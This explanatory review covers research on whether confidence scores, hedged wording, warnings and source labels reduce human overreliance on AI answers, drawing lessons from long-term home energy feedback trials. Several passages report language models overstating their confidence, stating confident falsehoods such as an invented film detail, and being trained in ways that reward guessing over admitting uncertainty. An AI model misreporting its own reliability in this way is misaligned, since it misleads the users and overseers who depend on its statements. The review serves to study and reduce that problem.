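# Do reliability and uncertainty indicators reduce overreliance on AI? The evidence, with lessons from home energy feedback

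## What overreliance is, and why home energy feedback is relevant

Overreliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting an AI output that is wrong. Lawyers have filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a chatbot had made up, and programmers have deployed generated code with security holes. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) discuss such cases in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* and trace the research on them back to older kinds of automation, where "misuse" meant relying on a machine too much and "disuse" relying on it too little. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make the mistake easier because their prose is equally fluent whether the content is true or false.

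Companies that sell AI products often show users reliability indicators, meaning anything that bears on how far to trust an output, such as a confidence score, hedged wording, a warning, a link to a source, or a label that marks a picture as AI-made. Whether these stop people from accepting wrong answers has to be tested both when people first see an indicator and after months of seeing it. Experiments with AI provide a fair amount of evidence on the first encounter but very little on the months that follow. Research on home energy feedback, which also gives people information in the hope that they will act differently, includes trials that ran for years.

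### Reliance and trust

Underreliance, the opposite of overreliance, occurs when a person whose own answer is wrong rejects an AI output that is right. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and one's own judgment when the AI is wrong. This goal differs from relying less, because someone who ignored every AI answer would never overrely but would also lose every correction the AI could have supplied.

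Some researchers define overreliance more broadly. Ibrahim and colleagues also include handing a system decisions that a person should not hand over, and they worry about life choices and ethical judgments that have no answer key. Experiments mostly use the narrow sense, because researchers can count accepted errors only if they know which answers were wrong.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisors, distinguishes trust from reliance. It treats trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as whether people act on that party's advice. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so they don't always match. A tired employee may copy out an answer she half doubts because checking it would take twenty minutes. Another may think highly of a system but still overrule it on a point he knows well.

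In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that people sometimes seemed to doubt a chatbot's answer but still accepted it. They had 77 participants do three tasks with a chatbot whose answers contained planted errors, and recorded their clicks, pastes and keystrokes. One pattern among the people who let the most errors through was to hesitate, ask the chatbot a follow-up question, and then adopt its answer anyway.

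*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, most of which also collected ratings of trust, confidence or usefulness. It concluded that such ratings do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on an AI appropriately. A survey showing that a label lowers trust in an AI therefore leaves open whether users accept fewer wrong answers. Testing whether indicators reduce overreliance requires evidence of what people did with the AI's answers.

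### The two-stage experiment

To know whether advice changed someone's answer, researchers need to know what the person would have answered without it. They usually ask the participant to answer a question alone, then show the AI's advice, then ask the same question again. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used some version of this design.

In a typical study, *To Rely or Not to Rely*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) recruited 400 online workers. Each worker answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. After each first attempt, workers saw advice from GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and could revise their answer. The researchers chose the advice so that good and bad suggestions appeared about equally often, because an experiment that rarely shows wrong advice cannot measure how people handle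 it.

Only disagreements count. If the person's first answer already matches the AI's, keeping it could reflect deference or independent judgment, and nobody can tell which. Bo and colleagues dropped those cases, which left 87% of the answers to the logic questions. From the disagreements come two rates:

- useful reliance = switches to right advice ÷ all cases in which the person starts wrong and the AI is right
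- overreliance = switches to wrong advice ÷ all cases in which the person starts right and the AI is wrong

Suppose an experiment produces 60 such cases. In 40 of them, the person's first answer is wrong and the AI's is right. In the other 20, the reverse is true.

| First answer | AI's advice | What the person does | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | 24 of 40 (60%) | Useful reliance |
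| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | 16 of 40 (40%) | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | 8 of 20 (40%) | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | 12 of 20 (60%) | Correct self-reliance |

Useful reliance is 60% and overreliance is 40%. Bo and colleagues also divide the first by the second, which gives 1.5 here. A ratio of 1 would mean that people follow good and bad advice equally often, as they would if they decided at random whether to follow it.

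Both rates matter, because overreliance can fall while people get fewer answers right. A warning could make people a quarter less willing to switch, whatever the advice. Useful switches would fall from 24 to 18 and harmful ones from 8 to 6. Overreliance would drop from 40% to 30%, but right final answers would also fall, from 36 to 32 out of 60. The ratio would stay at 1.5, because people would be more reluctant to switch but no better at telling good advice from bad. A different indicator could leave the 24 useful switches alone and halve the harmful ones to 4. Overreliance would then be 20%, and right answers would rise to 40. An experiment that reported only the fall in overreliance would count both as improvements.

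Papers differ on how to count cases in which the person starts with a wrong answer and the AI offers a different wrong answer. For multiple-choice questions, Bo and colleagues count switching to the AI's answer as overreliance, since the person has taken bad advice and gained nothing. The measure Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, now common in the field, leaves these cases out, as does the example above. For this reason alone, overreliance rates from two papers may not be directly comparable.

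Two-stage experiments may well also underestimate overreliance in casual chatbot use. Bo and colleagues required participants to answer before seeing the advice, partly to get paid strangers engaged with the task, and they warn that showing the advice together with the question can push overreliance artificially high. But in everyday use, people often ask a chatbot a question because they have no answer yet. The participants were also lay people or online workers in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, often doing tasks unrelated to their own work.

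### Kinds of indicator

Reliability indicators come in four main kinds:

- A confidence signal is specific to one answer and gives the chance that the answer is right. An example is "80% sure" beside a suggested diagnosis. Labels such as "low confidence", coloured highlights and hedged wording ("I think, but am not certain") do the same job less exactly.
- A warning is a general reminder that the AI can be wrong. Bo and colleagues tested one that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".
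- A source link leads to the material behind a claim, as when a chatbot's sentence about a tax rule ends in a link to the tax office's page.
- A provenance label marks content as made or altered by AI, or gives its origin. "AI-generated" under a photograph is the plainest case.

A standing warning is the same under every answer, so it cannot show which answers are wrong. At best, it prompts the reader to check. A source link makes checking easier, but the reader still has to click and read. A provenance label shows where something came from but not whether it is accurate, since AI-made text can be perfectly accurate.

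Only the confidence signal bears directly on whether to accept a particular answer. Its value depends on calibration (whether answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time) and discrimination (how well it separates right answers from wrong ones). It can also be hard to interpret. In the highlighting that Bo and colleagues tested, red marked words to which the language model had assigned a low probability as it generated them. A word can have a low probability because a synonym would fit equally well, so red does not necessarily mark a doubtful fact. The model can also assign a high probability to a false statement, which would then not be marked.

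### What people do with wrong answers

Any such indicator has to counter a strong tendency to rely on AI advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. All participants were asked the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. A randomly selected group had access to AI advice. In four experiments, this group could ask for advice on each question; in the last, it appeared automatically.

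The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. They asked about small visual details, which seldom appear in online text and for which the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, tended to produce false answers. For example, Monica drives a Toyota Aygo in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but the model answered that she drives a 2007 Fiat 500 and added that the car suited her character well.

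In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people with AI declined 6%. In a repeat with new participants, the figures were 44% and 3%. Showing the advice without participants asking for it did not weaken the effect. In that experiment, when no money was at stake, people without AI declined 35% of the questions and people with AI declined 1%.

Most of the additional answers were wrong, as expected given the questions. More importantly, accuracy also fell. Among participants with no money at stake, those without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and those with it got 9.2%. If the AI had only led people to give wrong answers where they would otherwise have left blanks, the number of right answers would not have changed. As Marcoccia and colleagues point out, the advice must have replaced answers that people knew or could have worked out. Yet people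 with the AI were more confident. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average rating without stakes, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 29.6 for people on their own and 75.9 for people with the AI. Small payments for accuracy reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

These figures describe what people do when the AI is wrong, not how often it is wrong. When the researchers put the same questions to three leading models in July 2026, all three failed on Monica's car but were frequently right on the rest. No one has tested whether people give up answering "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually correct. The experiments also don't provide an overreliance rate like the one calculated above, because participants didn't commit to an answer before seeing the advice. They do show an outcome that the two rates don't capture, in which a person who would have admitted ignorance instead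 holds a false belief with some confidence.

### Home energy feedback

A home energy report is a letter or, often now, an email that compares a household's energy use with that of similar neighbours and gives tips for saving. *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions* (Allcott and Rogers, 2014) describes the version from the American company Opower. The front page compares the household with 100 neighbours in similar houses. The back might show how the household's use has changed since earlier years and give tailored advice, so a heavy summer user is more likely to read about efficient air conditioners. The reports arrive every month or every few months, with no end date, and 6.2 million households at 85 utilities were receiving them when the paper came out. An in-home display is a small screen that gives feedback continuously. Energy suppliers in Britain offer one alongside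 a smart meter, and the UK government defines it as showing near-real-time consumption in pounds, pence and kilowatt-hours. Great Britain had 41 million smart and advanced meters in homes and small businesses at the end of 2025, according to the UK government's *Smart metering roll out evaluation plan* (2026).

Utilities ran randomised trials on this feedback because they had to prove that it worked. *Opower*, J-PAL's summary of the research, explains that many American utilities send reports to meet state conservation requirements and need evidence of the savings. They can't count lights switched off the way a rebate scheme counts the refrigerators it paid for. For that reason, and because people recall such habits poorly, *Evaluation, Measurement, and Verification (EM&V) of Residential Behavior-Based Energy Efficiency Programs* (Todd, Stuart and colleagues, 2012), a guide for regulators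 and utilities, recommended random assignment. The savings are also small, a percent or two, and ordinary variation easily hides them. *No Customer Left Behind* (Banta, Monohon and colleagues) describes an Oregon cooperative that emailed reports to every customer it could reach and so had no control group. Consumption fell by about 1,000 kilowatt-hours between the two periods compared, ten times the expected saving, but it fell just as much among customers who got no reports. Random assignment avoids this problem because the utility chooses by lot which households get reports, then compares their meter readings with those of the other households.

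Home energy feedback is relevant to AI because it targets a similar kind of behaviour. Leaving a light on and accepting a chatbot's answer are both small acts that people repeat often and with little attention. In both cases, someone provides information to try to change the behaviour, and people grow used to that information. The energy trials lasted long enough to show what happens when they do. Allcott and Rogers followed 234,000 households at three sites. Some received reports for 60 months in a row, while the utilities stopped sending them to others, chosen at random, after about two years. By contrast, half the participants in the experiment by Bo and colleagues finished in under ten minutes, and the researchers doubted that a fixed disclaimer would keep its effect in long use. The aims also differ, because an energy report succeeds whenever consumption falls, whereas a reliability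 indicator has to reduce the acceptance of wrong answers without reducing the acceptance of right ones.

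## How informative a confidence signal must be to help

A confidence signal can help people reject wrong answers while keeping right ones only if it tends to differ between the two. A signal can have this property, called discrimination, without being calibrated, and vice versa.

### Calibration and discrimination

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of someone who attaches 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. These ratings discriminate perfectly, since anyone who noticed the pattern could pick out every error, but they are terribly calibrated because the answers marked 99% are never right. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the reverse case, a forecaster who always gives the overall rate. An AI that is right on 80% of questions and marks every answer "80% sure" is perfectly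 calibrated, but its users learn nothing about which answers to doubt.

A common measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. A value of 0.5 means the signal contains no information about which answers are right, and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. The simplest measure of calibration is the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so an AI that averages 85% confidence and 70% accuracy is overconfident by 15 points.

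Li and Steyvers (2025) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that poor calibration is easier to repair than a failure to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Once a developer knows that answers marked 99% are right half the time, the product can display 50% instead. But relabelling cannot separate a right answer from a wrong one if both received the same score.

### When to set an AI answer aside

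Suppose a person wants as many right answers as possible and can either accept the AI's answer or use their own. Li and Steyvers formalise the best policy, which is to set the AI's answer aside only when

own chance of being right > P(AI right | signal)

The right-hand side is the chance that the AI is right, given the signal on that answer. To see what the rule implies, take 100 AI answers, of which 80 are right, and a signal that flags 30 of them as doubtful:

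| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 14 | 53% |
| Not flagged | 64 | 6 | 91% |
| All answers | 80 | 20 | 80% |

The flag catches 14 of the 20 errors and marks only 16 of the 80 right answers, which works out to an AUC of 0.75. Even so, slightly more than half of the flagged answers are right. Someone who sets aside all 30 removes 14 errors and loses 16 right answers. Rejecting 30 answers at random would remove 6 errors and lose 24 right answers, so the flag is much better than indiscriminate doubt. Whether it improves the final result depends on what replaces the rejected answers:

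| Person's own accuracy on the flagged questions | Right answers out of 100 after replacing all 30 | Change from accepting everything |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 73 | −7 |
| 53% | 80 | 0 |
| 70% | 85 | +5 |
| 90% | 91 | +11 |

In every row, the number of AI errors the person accepts falls from 20 to 6, but in the top row the person ends up with seven fewer right answers.

People may be less accurate on the flagged questions than they are overall, because questions that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. But their "own answer" can be one they look up. Someone with a dependable source should check the flagged answers if it's worth the time, since checking those 30 finds 14 errors, while checking 30 at random finds about 6.

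People can also do better by applying the rule question by question. Suppose the 30 flagged questions include 10 on familiar topics, where the person is right 90% of the time, and 20 on unfamiliar ones, where they are right 30% of the time. Replacing all 30 AI answers with the person's own gives a total of 79 right, one fewer than accepting every AI answer. Replacing only the 10 on familiar topics gives about 84, provided the AI is equally accurate on both groups.

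A person who is right on 40% of the flagged questions should ignore this flag, because the AI does better than that even on those questions. If the flag marked the same 14 errors but only 6 right answers, the AI would be right on 30% of the flagged questions, and using the person's answers there would raise the total number of right answers from 80 to 82. Li and Steyvers show that someone with almost no chance of being right should always accept the AI's answer, however good the signal.

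The threshold also rises as the AI improves. If an AI is right on 950 of 1,000 questions, a flag that still catches 70% of errors and marks 20% of right answers would flag 35 errors and 190 right answers, so 84% of the flagged answers would be right. Only a person who could get more than 84% of those questions right would gain by replacing the AI's answers with their own.

Calibration matters because people have to read P(AI right | signal) off the display. With the first flag, a person who is right on 70% of the flagged questions will get 85 answers right by following the rule if the display shows "53% sure" on flagged answers and "91% sure" on the others. If it shows "85% sure" and "99% sure" instead, the discrimination is the same, but a person who takes the figures literally will accept every answer and get 80 right.

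### Experiments that varied the signal

Li and Steyvers tested the effect of discrimination on 110 people, who watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was the most common. They answered, saw an AI's answer with a confidence score, and could then revise. Each person did 100 rounds with one of five AIs:

| AI accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
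|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

When the confidence scores were uninformative, people ended up about as accurate as the AI alone. With an AUC of 0.76, close to that of the flag in the example, they did only slightly better than the AI. The improvements were large at AUCs of 0.89 and 0.99. An AI that was right just 55% of the time helped more than most of the more accurate ones, because its confidence scores almost always separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Chatbot users may benefit less, since participants saw the correct answer after every round and could learn what the scores meant.

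*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, each with 126 people, that varied the calibration of an AI's confidence. Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, and unaided people were right 65% of the time. The AI's accuracy was 70% in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

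In the first experiment, people switched to wrong advice at a rate of 41% with the overconfident AI and 28% with the calibrated one. With the underconfident AI, they failed to take right advice at a rate of 83%, compared with 73% with the calibrated one. Advice raised accuracy by 12 points when the AI was calibrated, but by only about 7 when it was over- or underconfident. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident.

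The second experiment gave new participants that information. During a practice round, the researchers told them whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and showed them which answers were right. This time 74% recognised overconfidence, and the rate of switching to wrong advice fell from 41% to 32%. But the rate of failing to take right advice rose from 73% to 80%, and the 8-point gain in accuracy was not significantly different from before. People did more than subtract ten points from the displayed figure; they also trusted the AI's answers less, although these were just as accurate. *Learning to Trust* (2026) tested whether longer practice might teach people to correct the figure itself.

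In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants chose one of five answers, saw a suggestion from a simulated AI labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on 10 puzzles. The label matched whether the suggestion was right on 8 puzzles (high confidence when it was right, low when it was wrong), was reversed on 7, and was medium on the other 5.

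Accuracy rose by 20 points on the puzzles with fitting labels and by 2 points on those with reversed labels. The reversed labels led people to follow wrong advice and reject right advice more often. The researchers' index of overreliance, which compares the odds of giving up a right answer for wrong advice with the odds of keeping it, was 0.46 with reversed labels and 0.14 with fitting ones. A similar index for rejecting right advice was 6.29 with reversed labels and 0.54 with fitting ones.

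Fregosi and colleagues call the two kinds of label "calibrated" and "miscalibrated", but the labels also differ in discrimination. The calibrated labels always show higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones, while the miscalibrated labels do the reverse, so we can't tell from the experiment which property mattered. The two kinds also appeared on different puzzles in a fixed order, and some of the gap may come from the puzzles. The results do show that people tend to follow a confidence label even when it is misleading.

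### Confidence in current language models

The easiest way to get a confidence signal from a language model is to ask how confident it is. Recent tests mostly find that the figures it gives usefully distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones but overstate the model's accuracy.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on open problems in geometric analysis that the model chose and rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. On the 87 valid problems, its average estimate was 62%, but it solved only 9, or 10%. The estimates had an AUC of 0.71 for distinguishing solved from unsolved problems. The model solved 5% of the problems it had rated at 50–59% and 38% of the eight it had rated at 80–89%. A mathematician could use the estimates to decide which problems to try first, but would be badly misled by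 taking them as probabilities. The model made these forecasts before starting work on exceptionally hard problems, so the gap between confidence and success may be smaller for a finished answer to an ordinary question.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, asked models for an answer and a probability on standard multiple-choice tests. On 8,000 text questions, answers with higher confidence were generally more accurate, but several models were strongly overconfident. On 1,000 questions that included images, all eight models tested were overconfident on average. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 10 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by 60 points for the worst model.

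Not all models are overconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, and Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on every type of question. Five models did worse than this guessing strategy. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 even though it was one of Google's newer models at the time, so users cannot assume that a newer model's confidence figures are more trustworthy.

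A model's confidence may help separate its right answers from its wrong ones without using all the information the model has. Servajean and Servajean compared how well models' confidence did this with the best that their performance on the task would allow. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 all fell short of that maximum on three simple tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, though some results came close.

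The quality of the signal also depends on the situation. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a model answered mathematics questions and reported its confidence, either directly or within a game that gave it strategic incentives. Its average confidence was 28.5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones when it was asked directly, but 13.9 points higher in the game. Among answers with at least 90% confidence, 87% were right outside the game and 74% within it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found that when Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as an agent, taking several steps to answer each question, it overstated its reliability at every step. Developers therefore need to test a confidence display in the product that will use it.

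Confidence signals can also come from the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, which can be more informative than the confidence it states. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time whether or not they are right. The spread of their next-word probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than their stated confidence does.

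*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) examines the internal numbers a model computes while producing its output. The researchers could extract a well-calibrated estimate of whether the answer was right from these numbers, but it was almost unrelated to the confidence the model stated. Adjusting the stated confidence to match this estimate improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. Companies that run their own models could build such a signal into a product, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out that developers who rent access to a commercial model often cannot see even the word probabilities.

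### Confident wording across languages

Chatbots more often express confidence in words than in numbers. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) examined both the wording and how people respond to it. They gave three models the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and prompted the models to express certainty or doubt in each answer. Native or fluent speakers rated how strong GPT-4o's expressions were, and classifiers trained on those ratings rated the expressions from two Llama 3.1 models.

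Strongly worded answers, such as "I am 100% sure it is", were often wrong. With GPT-4o, 15% of them were wrong on average, from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. The averages for the larger and smaller Llama models were 39% and 49%. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong wording than when it hedged. The Llama models were about equally accurate either way, so their wording gave almost no indication of which answers were right. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

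To measure reliance, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw difficult geography questions in English and in the other language, along with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. People relied on strongly worded replies 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The researchers multiplied these rates by the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong to estimate the chance that a person would rely on a strongly worded wrong answer. For GPT-4o, the estimate was 7% in English and 12% in Japanese.

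GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions were weak, as the language's conventions would suggest. But the same people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedging offered little protection against overreliance. A phrase that expresses real doubt in one language may be ordinary politeness in another, so developers cannot assume that a translated hedge will have the same effect.

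### Why training can favour confident wording

Reinforcement learning from human feedback may be part of the explanation. Developers ask raters to choose the better of two answers, many times over. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, and adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Suppose two answers contain the same error but only one is hedged. A rater who cannot spot the error may prefer the one that sounds sure. If raters do this often, the reward model learns to give higher scores to confident wording, and the language model learns to produce it whether or not the answer is right.

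*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that this happens, because raters penalise answers that admit uncertainty. Its account is plausible, but it offers no new measurements. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work that suggests the same cause and a second one in the text models first learn from. In online forums, people often sound certain when they ask questions and hedge when they answer them, which could teach models to associate confident wording with not knowing. However, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a 2023 finding that when models trained with human feedback state their confidence in words, it can be better calibrated than their internal probabilities, though still too high.

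Training on questions with known answers can create a similar problem. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a common scheme that gives 1 point for a right final answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. The scheme rewards guessing and does not reward stating confidence accurately.

One remedy is to make the reward also depend on stated confidence, for example by subtracting a penalty based on the Brier score. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%, so an honest figure is best. However, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that some reward schemes push models towards overconfidence and others towards underconfidence.

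## What confidence scores and hedged wording change at first sight

A confidence signal affects a decision only if the user notices it, works out what it means, and becomes more or less sure of the answer. The user then accepts the answer, rejects it or checks it. Even an informative signal can fail at any of these steps. Most experiments cover only some of them, and some measure users' opinions but not their behaviour.

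### Noticing the signal

In ordinary use, chatbots often give no signal that an answer is uncertain. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that language models, when nobody prompted them to hedge, hedged on 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. Anyone who doubted only the hedged answers would therefore have missed 75% of the errors. The models' wording distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

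Users can ask a chatbot how sure it is, but few do so regularly. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI chatbots at least once a month. Only 39 said they never checked a chatbot's answers, and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were searching online, reading the chatbot's sources and seeing what other people had written about the topic. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common. Yet 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about a health question, and 59% thought so even for everyday matters such as recipes. A product therefore has to display this information unprompted.

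### What people think "85% confident" means

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29 who used AI every day or every week. They showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects, with its confidence given as a label, a percentage or a phrase. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, and most preferred a percentage because it seemed more exact. But they had different ideas of what a figure such as 85% measured:

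- the chance that the answer is right, which leaves a 15% chance that it is wrong
- the share of the answer that is accurate, so that about one statement in seven is false
- the share of the answer that comes from the cited source, which is little comfort if the source is wrong
- a sign that the AI has already checked its answer

Several interviewees switched between meanings during the conversation. Only the first meaning matches calibration as researchers measure it. The last could increase overreliance, because a user who holds it will see 85% as a reason not to check. One interviewee drew this conclusion about a very confident answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". The interviews show that a precise number can still be ambiguous, though eight young people are too few to show how common each reading is. Warren and colleagues suggest that products explain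 what a score represents and how the system arrived at it.

Hedged wording is open to interpretation too. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which an AI search engine hedged some of its answers to medical questions. Afterwards, the researchers asked the 186 participants who had seen hedges why the system expressed uncertainty. A majority, 102, thought it had been unable to answer the question, for instance because it had found conflicting information. Ten thought the question was inherently hard. Both explanations give people a reason to check the answer. A few participants instead thought the system was avoiding liability or trying to seem more human, which would give them little reason to doubt the hedged answer in particular.

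The wording of the hedge affected how people explained the AI's uncertainty. Of those who saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but..."), 21% attributed the uncertainty to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but..."). The impersonal group more often attributed it to the question or the available evidence.

### How far a signal changes belief

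Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults one phone screenshot each, with a question and a chatbot's answer about the care of a snake plant, a simple physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half of the answers were deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw a small confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent confidence bubble, source icons, or source icons with a sentence that expressed confidence or doubt. Both right and wrong answers appeared with high and low confidence. Participants rated the answer and the chatbot but had no decision to make, so the experiment measured the indicators' effect on opinion, not behaviour.

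On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 on average when an arbitrary label showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. That difference is small, about a sixth of the standard deviation of the ratings, but whether the answer was actually correct made no more difference. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, even though the wrong answers included advice to water a snake plant every day and a drug dose several times too high.

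The format made little difference. Before participants knew whether the answer was right, those who saw the small confidence label trusted the chatbot most, followed by those who saw source icons. Those who saw percentages, which most interviewees had preferred, trusted it least. Even the significant gaps were no more than about 0.16 standard deviations. Showing the signal more prominently in a bubble had no advantage over the small label. Participants who saw source icons with a sentence about confidence felt best equipped to judge the answer, with an average of 3.5 against 3.3 for the bubble, although they saw only a screenshot and could not open the sources.

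The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right and asked for new ratings. The differences between indicator types disappeared, and people's trust depended overwhelmingly on correctness. Indicators can still be useful, because people need a confidence signal before they know whether an answer is right. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after a display of high confidence and by 0.41 after one of low confidence. It fell most when a confident answer turned out to be wrong.

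Doubt expressed in the answer itself can affect belief much more strongly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people judge 40 AI answers each and estimate the chance that each was right. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with AUCs of about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. The explanations therefore left out much of the information about uncertainty that developers could have obtained from inside the models.

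The researchers gave other participants explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each drop in stated certainty clearly lowered people's estimates, for all three models and for both multiple-choice and trivia questions. This effect may have been stronger than the one Warren and colleagues found partly because each person saw all three wordings and could compare them, which someone shown a single screenshot cannot do.

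People were also more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation. But long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when replies gave only the answer and a phrase about certainty. A long explanation can therefore counteract a hedge at the start of the reply.

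Steyvers and colleagues estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence by keeping only the judgments in which it happened to match, such as those of "I am not sure" replies when the model's confidence was low. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than with ordinary explanations. Participants saw every wording at every level of confidence, although a summary from the authors' university, UC Irvine (2025), describes the wording as linked to the model's confidence. The estimated benefit comes from selecting data afterwards, and people who used a chatbot with consistently accurate hedges might learn to take them more seriously.

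### Fewer wrong answers accepted

The best evidence that hedging can reduce overreliance comes from the experiment by Kim and colleagues, which measured behaviour. They asked 404 American online workers eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them consult any source. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, an AI search engine. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. For two of these groups, half the answers opened with a hedge instead of a plain "Yes" or "No", in the first person for one group and impersonal for the other. The researchers chose the hedged answers at random, so a hedge gave no information about which answers were wrong.

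First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI from 81% to 75% and raised the accuracy of people's final answers from 64% to 73%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, which were not statistically significant. A further analysis, which the researchers had not planned in advance, separated the questions on which the AI was right from those on which it was wrong:

| What people saw | Gave the AI's answer when it was right | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong |
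|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 35% |
| AI without hedges | 89% | 67% |
| AI with impersonal hedges on half its answers | 89% | 60% |
| AI with first-person hedges on half its answers | 90% | 52% |

With first-person hedges, people accepted fewer wrong answers and just as many right ones. When the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people without AI, 35% of whom reached the same wrong answer. The groups shown "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear" did not differ significantly in agreement with the AI or in accuracy, so an advantage for the first-person wording is plausible but unproven.

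Random hedges could improve accuracy by prompting people to check the AI's answers. People who check will confirm some right answers and discover some wrong ones, whether or not the hedge was justified. Participants did report more checking when answers were hedged. In the first-person group, they said they had done their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones, and had relied on the AI's answer in 57% of hedged cases and 73% of unhedged ones. One participant wrote that they searched on Google "When the AI wasn't certain".

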